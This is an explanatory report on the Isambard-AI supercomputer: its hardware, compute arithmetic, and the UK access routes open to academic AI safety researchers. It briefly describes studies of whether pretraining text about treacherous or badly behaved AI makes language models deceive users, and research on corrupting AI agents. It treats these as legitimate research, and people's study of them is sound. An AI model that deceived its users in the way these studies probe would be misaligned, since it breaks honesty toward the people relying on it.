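# Isambard-AI and public computing power for academic AI safety research in the UK

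## What Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource are

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence at the University of Bristol. It is named after Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the nineteenth-century engineer of Bristol's suspension bridge. The UK government paid for it, and university researchers, small companies and public bodies can apply to use it for free. It is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national service that also includes a machine at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 AI chips from the American company Nvidia. In November 2025 it ranked 11th on the TOP500, the international league table of supercomputers, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. A year later it ranked 15th, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026).

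AI safety was one of several reasons ministers gave for building the machine. AI safety is the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of this research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities do it too, but some experiments need more computing power than a university normally owns.

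### Compute, and why some safety questions need so much of it

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed to draw images. They suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) awards time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so 100 GPUs running for ten hours use 1,000 GPU hours.

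A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, which is usually the more expensive stage, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then uses far less data to shape how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions or refuses to help someone build a weapon. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Training adjusts billions of numbers called parameters, and a model is open-weight if anyone can download, inspect and modify its trained parameters. The frontier labs keep the parameters of their strongest models private, so most outsiders can only send those models questions and read the replies.

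Plenty of safety research needs little computing power by these standards. Testing whether a chatbot will give up dangerous information under pressure only requires running the model, and studying how a small open-weight model works internally may need only a handful of GPUs. Investigating how a model came to behave as it does takes more computing power.

A research group might suspect that stories about treacherous machines in the pretraining text make a model more likely to deceive its users. To test this, the group has to pretrain at least two models, one with the stories and one without, because a finished model has learnt from all of its text together and questioning it can't isolate the effect of the stories. The models need the same design, size, amount of text and training settings, since any other difference between them could explain a difference in behaviour. Two runs on identical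 text from different random starting points also produce slightly different models, so a careful group trains each version several times. The total computing time is the number of versions of the text, times the number of runs per version, times the GPU hours for one run. If one run takes 10,000 GPU hours, a study with four versions and three runs of each takes 120,000.

Researchers could use less compute by taking an existing open-weight model and training it a little further on the stories. But that tests the effect of adding the material late, after the model's general tendencies have formed, and the result may not hold for pretraining.

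### From the 2023 review to the full machine

The AIRR began as a recommendation in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), which a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, delivered to ministers that March. The panel found that researchers across the UK had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips in total, then the standard for serious AI work. Leonardo, a single public machine in the EU, had 14,000, and Meta had trained its models on 21,400 in 2022.

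In one example of the shortage from the review, researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind used neural networks to try to solve a central equation of quantum chemistry. They relied on a grant of 850,000 GPU hours on a German supercomputer, because no public facility in the UK could support training on that scale and commercial cloud services cost too much. Even with exclusive use of 1,000 GPUs, more than the UK's entire public stock of A100s, the project would have taken about five weeks.

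The panel asked for an AI Research Resource (AIRR) of at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips by the summer of 2023, enough for every AI researcher in the country to try out ideas and for some large training runs. That month the government accepted the idea as part of a £900 million plan for national computing, with £100 million for the AIRR. It missed the summer deadline, and named Bristol as the host on 13 September 2023 in *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*. At that point Isambard-AI was the whole of the AIRR.

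Seven weeks later, as the UK opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government tripled the AIRR's budget to £300 million and assigned £225 million of it to Isambard-AI, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. It also added a second machine, Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. Dawn had just over 1,000 Intel chips, came from a partnership with Dell and the small British firm StackHPC, and was due to start work within two months on problems in fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling. It is less clear how much the government eventually spent. Salmon puts the investment behind this first stage at £250 million, £50 million below the announced total.

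The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* split the Bristol project into two phases. Phase 1 was to add 168 AI chips by the end of March 2024 to Isambard 3, another supercomputer the university was already installing. Phase 2, the main machine, was to be working by 30 September 2024 and serve researchers for five years, with an option for a sixth. The grant pays for electricity, security and staff as well as hardware.

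Phase 1 came online in 2024 and entered the TOP500 at number 129. Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* reported that the AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced AI, would be among its first users, although the University of Bristol dates the first pilot work by early users to late 2024. The other 5,280 chips were due in summer 2024, but engineers installed them in early 2025. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, formally switched on the full machine on 17 July 2025, and researchers began using it in August.

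Isambard-AI was about ten months late under the grant terms, though it went from funding to operation in less than two years, compared with the three to five years the university says is usual for a system of this size. The delay may still matter to users, because the grant period ends in December 2029. Unless the funder extends it, the full machine will have had just under four and a half years of service instead of five.

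In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The service's official page, the UK government's *AI Research Resource*, now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith, Dawn's successor at Cambridge.

### Who does what

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, built Isambard-AI with the manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and runs it day to day. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, passed the Treasury's money to Bristol and handles most applications for time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR).

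Until the summer of 2026, the sponsoring department above them was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which most documents about the machine still name. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out how the Prime Minister broke up DSIT that July, shared out its work, and turned the Department for Business and Trade into the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office did not list the AIRR among the transfers. But Salmon reports that the renamed department published the official evaluation of the AIRR in November 2026, so it has evidently taken over as sponsor.

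It has also taken over the government's Sovereign AI Unit, according to Computer Weekly. The unit's £500 million programme, Sovereign AI, invests in British AI start-ups and gives them dedicated time on Isambard-AI, so they use the same chips as the universities.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It has privileged access to Isambard-AI but does not own or run it or the rest of the AIRR. It started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. AISI and the AIRR both belonged to DSIT while that department existed. The July 2026 changes moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, so the government's main body for AI safety and its main computer for AI research are now in different departments. By October, AISI and the Cabinet Office were issuing announcements together,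 including the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### How far safety was a purpose of the machine

The 2023 review's panel argued for an AIRR to keep British AI researchers internationally competitive, rather than on safety grounds. It came closest to discussing safety when it warned that a country short of compute could not steer frontier AI towards its own values. *Future of compute review*, an evidence submission in the University of Cambridge's repository, had put more emphasis on safety. It urged more computing capacity for academics, especially those working on beneficial uses of AI and on its safety and security, and argued that whoever has large-scale compute sets the interests and incentives that shape the technology.

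In September the UK government promised that the Bristol machine would support work on the "safe use" of AI, among many other things. In November it put safety first, ahead of drug discovery and clean energy. It said the two computers would help researchers find out how to "make the most advanced models of AI safe", and that the Frontier AI Taskforce would have priority access for work on risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

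Ministers were speaking at a summit on AI safety, which surely influenced that order. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who led the project at Bristol, described the machine differently in the same month. In Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges £225m to fund University of Bristol AI supercomputer build*, he named robotics, big data, climate research and drug discovery as the fields that stood to gain.

The grant terms are better evidence than either, because they bind the university and were not written for publicity. They list support for "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among the purposes of the money, so safety was more than summit publicity. However, the same sentence also covers research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies in general, and the project description reserves no share of the machine's time for safety work.

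In the AI Safety Institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised the institute priority access to the AIRR. It gave academic safety researchers a vaguer assurance. It acknowledged that the development of advanced AI was "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society" and said that the institute would work to bring them in, but did not say how much compute, if any, this would involve.

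By the time the full machine opened, a different government was in office and the emphasis had shifted again. In its launch announcement, *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*, the UK government promised priority to projects that served economic growth and the health service. It gave the examples of software for reading prostate scans and a search for cleaner chemical reactions, and did not mention AI safety or AISI. This change in what ministers advertised does not mean safety work was excluded. The University of Bristol still lists AI security among the machine's uses, including research into how easily AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can be corrupted.

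University researchers lack access to the most advanced AI models as well as computing power, and Isambard-AI does not give them that access. When the institute was founded, most testing of these models took place inside the companies that made them, and the UK government noted that outsiders could not verify the results. In its *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, the research organisation GovAI criticised the review and proposed helping academics get access to large pretrained models, as well as setting rules for how compute providers and AI companies should behave.

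Free time on Isambard-AI can therefore help most when a group needs to train its own models, as in the experiment with the treacherous machines, and least when the group is studying a company's private system. A good deal of safety research falls between those two cases, and the question is how much of the work that only frontier labs could do before is now possible for university researchers with free public compute.

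## What the hardware can do, worked out in GPU hours

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each of which combines a general-purpose processor (a CPU) with an H100 GPU, the successor to the A100s counted in the 2023 review. The superchips are grouped in fours into 1,362 nodes. BriCS's *System Specifications* lists 96 GB of memory for each GPU, which gives each node 384 GB of GPU memory. Programs can also use 460 GB of memory on each node's CPUs.

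GPU memory limits the size of the model a group can load. Researchers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB and fits easily on one GPU, while one with 70 billion takes 140 GB and needs two. A trillion-parameter model takes 2,000 GB and needs at least six nodes. Training needs several times more memory than inference because the software also stores an adjustment and some running averages for every parameter.

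Large training runs use many GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly. *Isambard-AI* (2024), the technical paper on the machine by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, describes a network in which every superchip has its own link of 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second. The connection between the CPU and GPU inside a superchip carries 900 GB per second, so data moves far more slowly between superchips than within one.

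The main storage system holds about 20 petabytes on flash drives, and a smaller one adds 3.5 petabytes. Each project can store up to 200 terabytes. A training text of 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) takes up only about 2.2 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

The University of Bristol proposed 3,000 GPUs for Isambard-AI in July 2023. The government then asked for the largest system that the site's 5-megawatt supply could support, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia fit in 5,448. BriCS caps each superchip at 660 watts, although Nvidia's design allows up to 1,000. Even with the cap, the superchips alone can draw 3.6 megawatts. The cap may slow heavy training slightly.

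### What "21 exaflops" means

The University of Bristol puts Isambard-AI's AI performance at over 21 exaflops. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a speed of one exaflop is a billion billion (10¹⁸) of them per second. The figure is a theoretical maximum. Nvidia's datasheet for the GH200 lists a top speed of 3,958 trillion FLOP per second, and 5,448 chips at that speed make 21.6 exaflops.

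A program can reach that speed only by using 8-bit numbers, which are quick to process but imprecise because they can take only 256 different values. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI* (2025) states that the figure is for 8-bit work. Academic groups mostly train in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip's top speed.

Nvidia also assumes "sparsity" in its figure, a feature that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. Models in pretraining don't normally have this pattern, so the top speed halves again. That leaves 990 trillion FLOP per second for each chip and 5.4 exaflops for the whole machine.

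Real programs run slower still, because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Manufacturers tune their machines for the TOP500 ranking test, which solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Even so, TOP500 lists Isambard-AI at 216.5 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), or 78% of its theoretical maximum of 278.6. That run lasted only 58 minutes and used 1,260 of the 1,362 nodes, according to Lockwood's *Isambard AI*.

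Training a language model is usually less efficient than this test. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% of peak speed when estimating the size of computer needed for the largest training runs.

### The most the machine can supply in a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year. BriCS measures computing time in node hours, each equal to four GPU hours, so an award of 10,000 GPU hours appears in a user's account as 2,500 node hours.

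The ceiling assumes that every GPU is busy every hour of the year, with no repairs, upgrades or gaps between jobs. Each 1% of lost time removes about 477,000 GPU hours. The University of Bristol also has 5% of the machine for its own use, or up to 2.4 million GPU hours a year (Williams, 2025, *The Isambards*).

The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports close to 4,000 users in the first twelve months. Splitting the machine's maximum GPU hours equally would give each user about 12,000 a year, equivalent to running about 1.4 GPUs continuously.

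### One training run, worked through

The safety study *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used Isambard-AI to test whether training a model on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems changes how the model behaves, and found that it does. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

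A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, in FLOP, as 6 × parameters × tokens. To predict the next token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. The rule leaves out some work, mainly the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which make up a larger share of the compute in long documents.

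For one of these models, the rule gives:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 GPU hours for each model, or 72 million GPU seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives an average of about 320 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU, close to a third of the chip's 16-bit peak.

That average is lower than the speed of pretraining itself, because the 20,000 hours also include post-training. Tice and colleagues measured about 449 trillion FLOP per second per GPU on 256 GPUs. This is 45% of the peak, slightly higher than the 40% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that speed, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP would take only 14,000 GPU hours.

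Post-training doesn't obviously account for the other 6,000, since its main stage covered only about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. Some of the difference probably comes from less efficient post-training, pauses to save the model, and operations that the rule leaves out. For planning a project, 320 trillion is the safer number, because the slow hours also count against a group's allocation.

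At the $1.75 per GPU hour that Tice and colleagues assume, each model would cost about $35,000. Four versions would take 80,000 GPU hours, and three runs of each would take 240,000, about half a percent of the machine's yearly ceiling. Tice and colleagues saved some GPU time by using an existing pretrained model as one of their four main versions. They didn't repeat runs from different random starting points, citing limited resources.

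All 20,000 hours would take a little over three days on 256 GPUs. If the work spread perfectly over the whole machine, it would take 3.7 hours. A 30-day month of the whole machine at the same average speed comes to about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough for nearly 200 models like this one, or for a single model with 70 billion parameters and almost 11 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying the advertised 21 exaflops by a month would give a figure twelve times too high:

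| Speed assumed | Trillion FLOP per second, one GPU | Exaflops, whole machine | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak with sparsity | 3,958 | 21.6 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit peak without sparsity | 1,979 | 10.8 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit peak without sparsity | 990 | 5.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Average in the worked example | 320 | 1.7 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |

### Why no user gets the whole machine for a month

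Phase 1 and Phase 2 of Isambard-AI are physically separate and have separate storage, according to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so one job could use at most the 5,280 GPUs in Phase 2.

Projects share these GPUs through a job queue managed by Slurm, and each project has a fixed budget of node hours. A job starts only if the budget covers its full requested time. To use all of Phase 2 for a day, a project would need 126,720 GPU hours in its account, and everyone else's work would have to wait.

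No job can run for longer than 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* gives several reasons for the limit, including that long jobs hold up other users and that staff need regular chances to install security updates. Longer work has to be split into a chain of jobs. Each job saves a checkpoint (a copy of the unfinished model and the state of its training), and the next job continues from it. A month of training would need at least 30 jobs. BriCS won't lift the limit for individual projects, although it tells groups with a strong case to contact the body that awarded their computing time.

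Checkpoints also protect a run against hardware failures, which become more common as the run uses more GPUs. One faulty GPU can stop the whole run, because every training step depends on results from all of them. If each GPU failed once every five years (an illustrative rate), a run on 256 GPUs would be interrupted about once a week, and a run on 5,280 about every eight hours. Each failure would lose the work done since the last checkpoint.

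Adding GPUs also stops helping at some point. Tice and colleagues gave every GPU a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After each step, the GPUs pooled their results and made the same adjustment to every copy. In the main stage of pretraining, a step covered 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, so each of the 256 GPUs handled eight passages. On all of Phase 2, more than 3,000 GPUs would have had no passage to work on. The group could have put more text into each step, but beyond a certain size that brings little extra benefit. It could also have split each passage between several GPUs, but that would have increased network traffic.

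The network is too slow for the training to finish in under four hours. The training takes about 131,000 steps, which would leave a tenth of a second for each. In that time, every node would have to receive the pooled adjustments for 6.9 billion parameters, about 14 GB at two bytes each. A node's four links together carry 100 GB per second, so this transfer alone would take 0.14 seconds.

None of this is much of a problem for a run on 256 GPUs, which uses about 5% of Phase 2.

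### Software, queues and running finished models

A safety group that moves to Isambard-AI from a commercial cloud will probably have to rebuild some of its software. The GPUs are standard H100s, but the CPUs in the superchips use the Arm design, while most research servers use x86. Programs compiled for x86 will not run on Isambard-AI. According to Nvidia's datasheet, software for other Arm machines will work unchanged, but that doesn't help a group whose tools were all compiled for x86.

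BriCS reports that the usual tools for installing software now support Arm much better, though users still have to build some packages themselves. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* lists the standard tools researchers can use, including PyTorch for training models and vLLM for running them.

BriCS doesn't install or fix users' applications. It recommends containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Docker, the most popular container system, isn't available, but BriCS's *How Isambard works* points users to Apptainer, which can convert Docker containers. A converted container must still contain software built for Arm.

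This may cause extra trouble for researchers who study AI agents, because many tests run the agent in a Docker container so that it can't damage anything outside. These researchers would have to adapt the test as well as the model.

Setup mistakes can also waste GPU hours. Data should travel between nodes at about 23 GB per second, but a job can fall back to a slower connection if the group installs the wrong version of one communication library. A large training run could then use up its GPU hours while its GPUs wait for data.

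These difficulties take up staff time, which a small university group may find harder to spare than a company would. But a group doesn't need to write all the code itself. Tice and colleagues trained their models with GPT-NeoX, an open-source library, and credit open-source developers with saving them from building the training system. BriCS also publishes add-ons that give AI coding agents such as Claude up-to-date instructions for the machine.

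The queue suits safety research that can be split into many separate jobs. On Phase 2, one user can have 256 jobs running at once and 512 running or waiting, so it is easy to test many small models, or one model under hundreds of conditions. The queue is less convenient when a researcher wants to look at one result before deciding what to try next. For this work, BriCS sets aside a small pool of nodes where a job can use up to 16 GPUs for eight hours, at 1.5 times the normal charge. Users can also work in notebooks through a web browser, but those sessions go through the queue too.

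Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Tice and colleagues tested each model on 4,174 questions in eight formats, or about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt has 300 tokens, testing one model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One GPU could do that in under ten minutes at the average speed of the training run, although test software is often slower.

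A group that wants to question a large open-weight model over several weeks has to install the model, wait in the queue for enough GPUs to hold it, and start again when the job reaches its time limit. While the model is loaded, the group uses up GPU hours even when nobody is sending questions.

In mid-2026 BriCS was preparing to launch an inference service, which would keep models running and answer requests from many users. Doubleword, a start-up with funding from Sovereign AI, was working to make inference faster and cheaper on Isambard-AI. The service could remove most of the setup for researchers who only need a model's answers. Such services don't normally give access to a model's internals, so groups that want to study or change those will still have to reserve GPUs and load the model themselves.

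## What the published access rules offer a university safety group

BriCS runs Isambard-AI but cannot give anyone time on it or extend a project, according to BriCS's *Applying for Access*. A university safety group has to apply to UKRI, or to the University of Bristol if its leader works there. In December 2026 the only national route open to universities is Gateway, which offers 10,000 GPU hours, half of what Tice and colleagues used on a single model. UKRI has also run calls with awards of up to 1.4 million GPU hours, but the last one closed in July.

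### The routes and their sizes

By December 2026 the government, UKRI and the University of Bristol had offered computing time for AI through at least nine routes:

| Route | Who can apply | Size of one award | Time to use it | Who chooses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, other research bodies, charities, non-profits, firms | 10,000 GPU hours | 3 months | UKRI and government staff, partly by lottery | Open |
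| Rapid Access | Small and medium firms | 20,000 GPU hours | 3 months | UKRI and government staff | Open |
| Innovator | As for Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours | 6 months | Other applicants, partly by lottery | Closed 16 January 2026 |
| AI for Science | Universities, other research bodies, charities, firms | 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours | 6 months | Two appointed experts, partly by lottery | Closed 21 December 2025 |
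| AI open access | Universities, public bodies, firms and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | 6 or 12 months | Other applicants, partly by lottery | Closed 17 July 2026 |
| Cloud access | Small and medium firms | Up to £400,000 of commercial cloud credits | Not published | Government scoring, with a ballot if demand was too high | Closed 24 July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI call for researchers | Universities and public research bodies | Not published | "Short term" | Independent panel of AI researchers | Closed 7 July 2025 |
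| Sovereign AI awards for start-ups | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Not published | Sovereign AI | Closed |
| University of Bristol's share | Bristol staff | 4,000 GPU hours, plus top-ups | 1 year, renewable | University committee | Open |

Gateway is for first-time users and for groups that want to test their code before asking for more, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. It provides 10,000 GPU hours over three months, which is equivalent to running fewer than five GPUs around the clock. A group that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%, for a total of 15,000.

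Rapid Access is twice as large as Gateway. Its longest planned wait is two weeks, according to the Rapid Access version of UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, compared with about a month for Gateway. But only small and medium firms can apply, and the route is meant to help them develop products. UKRI welcomes collaborative projects, so a university group could perhaps take part as a firm's partner.

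Fixed budgets limited the number of winners in the larger calls. Innovator had 2 million GPU hours to share between Isambard-AI and Dawn, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. That was enough for 13 awards of the largest size or 40 of the smallest. The AI for Science call has 8 million GPU hours across the same two machines, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. That is enough for between eight and 40 awards.

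The *AI open access call* also had about 8 million GPU hours, all on Isambard-AI, and it took over the subjects that Innovator had covered. The budget was enough for 160 awards of the smallest size, but five of the largest would have used most of it.

Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year, and even the largest awards are a small share of that. The top Innovator award is 0.3%, the top AI for Science award is 2.1%, and the top open access award is 2.9%, equivalent to running 160 GPUs continuously for a year. The whole open access budget is about 17%.

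Start-ups can get nearly as much computing time as the largest university projects. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* sets the limit at 1 million GPU hours for each company. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists Cosine, which makes an AI coding assistant, and Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, among the first six companies to receive time. If all six received the maximum, they would have 6 million GPU hours, equal to three quarters of the open access budget. The government doubled the computing time for start-ups in June 2026, after they had asked for more than the machine could supply in a year (Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)).

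The July 2026 *Cloud access call* was also open only to firms. The government planned to give about 20 of them up to £400,000 each to spend with commercial cloud providers. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, was to lend software engineers to projects that needed them. A university group struggling to move its code to Isambard-AI's Arm processors could benefit from similar help.

### Bristol's own share

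According to Williams, the University of Bristol allocates its own 5% of the machine, and the sponsoring department allocates most of the rest. The National Composites Centre, the engineering research centre that houses Isambard-AI, has another 1%.

Under the University of Bristol's rules, each of its new research projects gets 1,000 node hours, or 4,000 GPU hours. The project leader can request up to five top-ups a year of 2,000 GPU hours each. When the machine has spare capacity, the university also makes one-off grants of up to 4,000 GPU hours, which expire after 31 days.

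A Bristol project starts with 4,000 GPU hours and has 14,000 for the year if it gets all five top-ups. BriCS describes Bristol's awards as considerably smaller than Gateway's, which is true of the initial hours but not of the full total. Bristol projects also have four times as long as Gateway projects to use their hours, and the university normally decides within a week. Safety researchers at Bristol therefore have an advantage over those elsewhere, at least for small and medium-sized experiments.

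### How UKRI picks the winners

A staff member from UKRI or the department gives each Gateway application a light review. The reviewer considers whether the project uses AI in a new way within the AIRR's scope, what it will produce and who will benefit. Applicants must also explain how the project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions (broad goals such as economic growth and a better health service) or another policy priority.

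The reviewer then places the application in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI shares out the available hours, starting with the top tier. If that tier has too many applications, UKRI draws lots, giving priority to people who have not used the AIRR before. Applications in the middle tier may get any remaining hours, again partly by lottery. UKRI does not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next round, so a group that gets no hours has to apply again.

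Gateway used to be less selective. In its November 2025 guidance, UKRI asked only whether a project was in scope, whether AIRR access would add value and whether anyone had raised compliance concerns. There was no lottery, though applicants could wait up to two months. UKRI has since made Gateway faster but harder to get into, as demand for the AIRR has begun to strain its capacity (a finding of the official evaluation, reported by Salmon). The question about government priorities is also new, and it could matter to safety groups because UKRI's listed priorities do not include AI safety.

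For Innovator and AI open access, UKRI used distributed peer review, in which applicants judge each other's proposals. Each applicant receives up to five proposals and has three to four weeks to review them, according to the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*. They give each proposal one to five stars and write comments, for which UKRI recommends at least 250 words. The comments go to the proposal's applicants unedited. Applicants may use generative AI to prepare proposals but not to write reviews.

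Applicants review each other's proposals, which gives them a reason to mark down their rivals. UKRI tries to prevent this by dividing the proposals into pools, each with its own budget, and arranging the reviews so that no applicant's scores affect the ranking of their own proposal. It also rejects proposals from applicants who review late or repeatedly give low scores without good reasons.

UKRI sorts the reviewed proposals into three tiers and funds them much as it funds Gateway applications. The lottery chooses only among proposals that have passed a quality threshold.

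Distributed peer review may not suit a safety group, though it saves UKRI from having to recruit reviewers. In the open access call, many of the other applicants probably worked on materials, fusion or medicine, and UKRI warns reviewers that they may receive proposals from outside their own discipline. A fusion scientist may struggle to tell whether an experiment on deception in language models is ambitious or routine, and must also judge how well the proposal matches the call's priority areas. Some applicants will know machine learning well, so a safety proposal may still get an expert reader, but the group can't count on it.

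The AI for Science call used two appointed reviewers with expertise in AI, science or supercomputing. UKRI had planned something similar for Innovator, but in December 2025, about five weeks before the deadline, it switched to a trial of distributed peer review.

### The conditions attached to an award

None of UKRI's routes pays for staff, so a university group needs another grant to cover the salaries of the people who write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. Even a group with money could lose much of a six-month project if it still has to hire someone, because UKRI does not accept requests to delay the start of a large award significantly.

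UKRI also restricts who can lead a project. For all three large calls, the leader of a university project had to be a lecturer or equivalent. Research software engineers could lead on the same terms. Gateway only requires a contract with the university that lasts longer than the project. A postdoctoral researcher can therefore lead a Gateway project, but would need a senior colleague to apply for anything bigger. At Bristol, postdoctoral researchers can be co-leads but not leads.

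UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have already used a smaller AIRR award. Those who had not had a trial month, and UKRI held back most of their hours until they showed that their work ran properly and could scale up, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours. That is about 14 GPUs running continuously for the month. A group pretraining a model on 256 GPUs would use that many hours in less than two days, provided that its software worked.

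The open access rules did not include a trial month, but reviewers considered whether applicants had used GPUs before and whether their research depended on getting more. A group new to large-scale training would do well to start with Gateway, though the wait for approval and the three months of computing time could delay its application for a larger award by about four months.

Under its *Resource Management Model*, BriCS expects projects to spread their use evenly over time, because using a year's hours in one month would be unfair to others. Open access projects also have usage quotas, although the government has not published their size. BriCS warns users that they will lose any hours left at the end of a project.

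Pretraining uses computing time in bursts, since a run like Tice and colleagues' lasts about three days on 256 GPUs. A group with four such runs to do and a six-month award could do one about every six weeks, which would spread its usage fairly well and leave time to study each model before training the next. Training all four at once would be harder, even if the group had a paper deadline.

UKRI and the government can also pause any of the large awards to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. In the open access version of UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, they promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Checkpoints would preserve the group's training progress, but the delay might still make it miss its deadline.

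Charities and other non-profits can apply to Gateway, and could also apply to the large calls. This matters in AI safety because a good deal of the research takes place outside universities. But only research organisations can use Gateway and the large calls for fundamental research. Other non-profits have to present their work as a feasibility study, industrial research or the development of a product or method, and pay part of the cost.

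Universities are exempt from the rules that limit how much of a project's costs computing time can make up. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the limit is 70%, so if UKRI valued the time at £70,000, the organisation would have to spend at least £30,000 of its own. The limit falls to 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. Every project has to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

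### Whether safety counts as a priority

The grant terms for Isambard-AI mention AI safety, but none of the published calls for researchers names it as a priority area. The calls also do not name alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

Gateway comes closest to covering safety research. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave), algorithms that can explain their decisions, bias detection, and the protection of private data. Much safety research would fit this list, which UKRI says is not exhaustive. Applicants would still have to connect their project to a policy priority, but the government's support for AISI should make that fairly easy.

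The AI for Science call was a poor match for a university safety group. It covered materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". The government's notice, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), limits the last category to new AI models and virtual systems that will help to automate science. A group could have proposed research on the safety of AI systems that do science, but a general study of why language models deceive people would have been out of place.

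The open access call kept these subjects but broadened the last one, "AI for scientific discovery", to include the development of new algorithms and software tools, which had previously come under Innovator. A training method that makes models more honest could have qualified as a new algorithm, and a program that detects dangerous behaviour could have qualified as a software tool. An experiment on how pretraining text affects behaviour is harder to place because it would mainly produce knowledge about models. The group would probably have had to emphasise the training method that might come out of it.

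Researchers could also have submitted some safety projects under one of the scientific fields. For example, removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model is plausibly related to engineering biology, and work on the reliability of medical chatbots to medical research. These proposals would have competed with projects that fitted the field more naturally.

Safety groups could make a better case on need. Reviewers in the open access call looked for research that depended on more computing power, and a controlled pretraining experiment clearly does. They also considered how applicants would handle ethical issues in conducting the project, but this criterion gave no extra credit for studying safety.

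The Sovereign AI call for researchers covered the most promising subject areas for a safety group. According to the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the government wanted projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Alignment and interpretability are arguably fundamental AI research, though the government was especially interested in "embodied AI", such as robots. A study of whether models can help with cyberattacks could have come under national security.

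However, the government published that call on 30 June 2025 and closed it on 7 July. It also wanted applicants who had already used GPUs for frontier AI research and lacked computing power rather than expertise. Few university safety groups could have shown this within a week unless they already had a project planned and a record of training large models.

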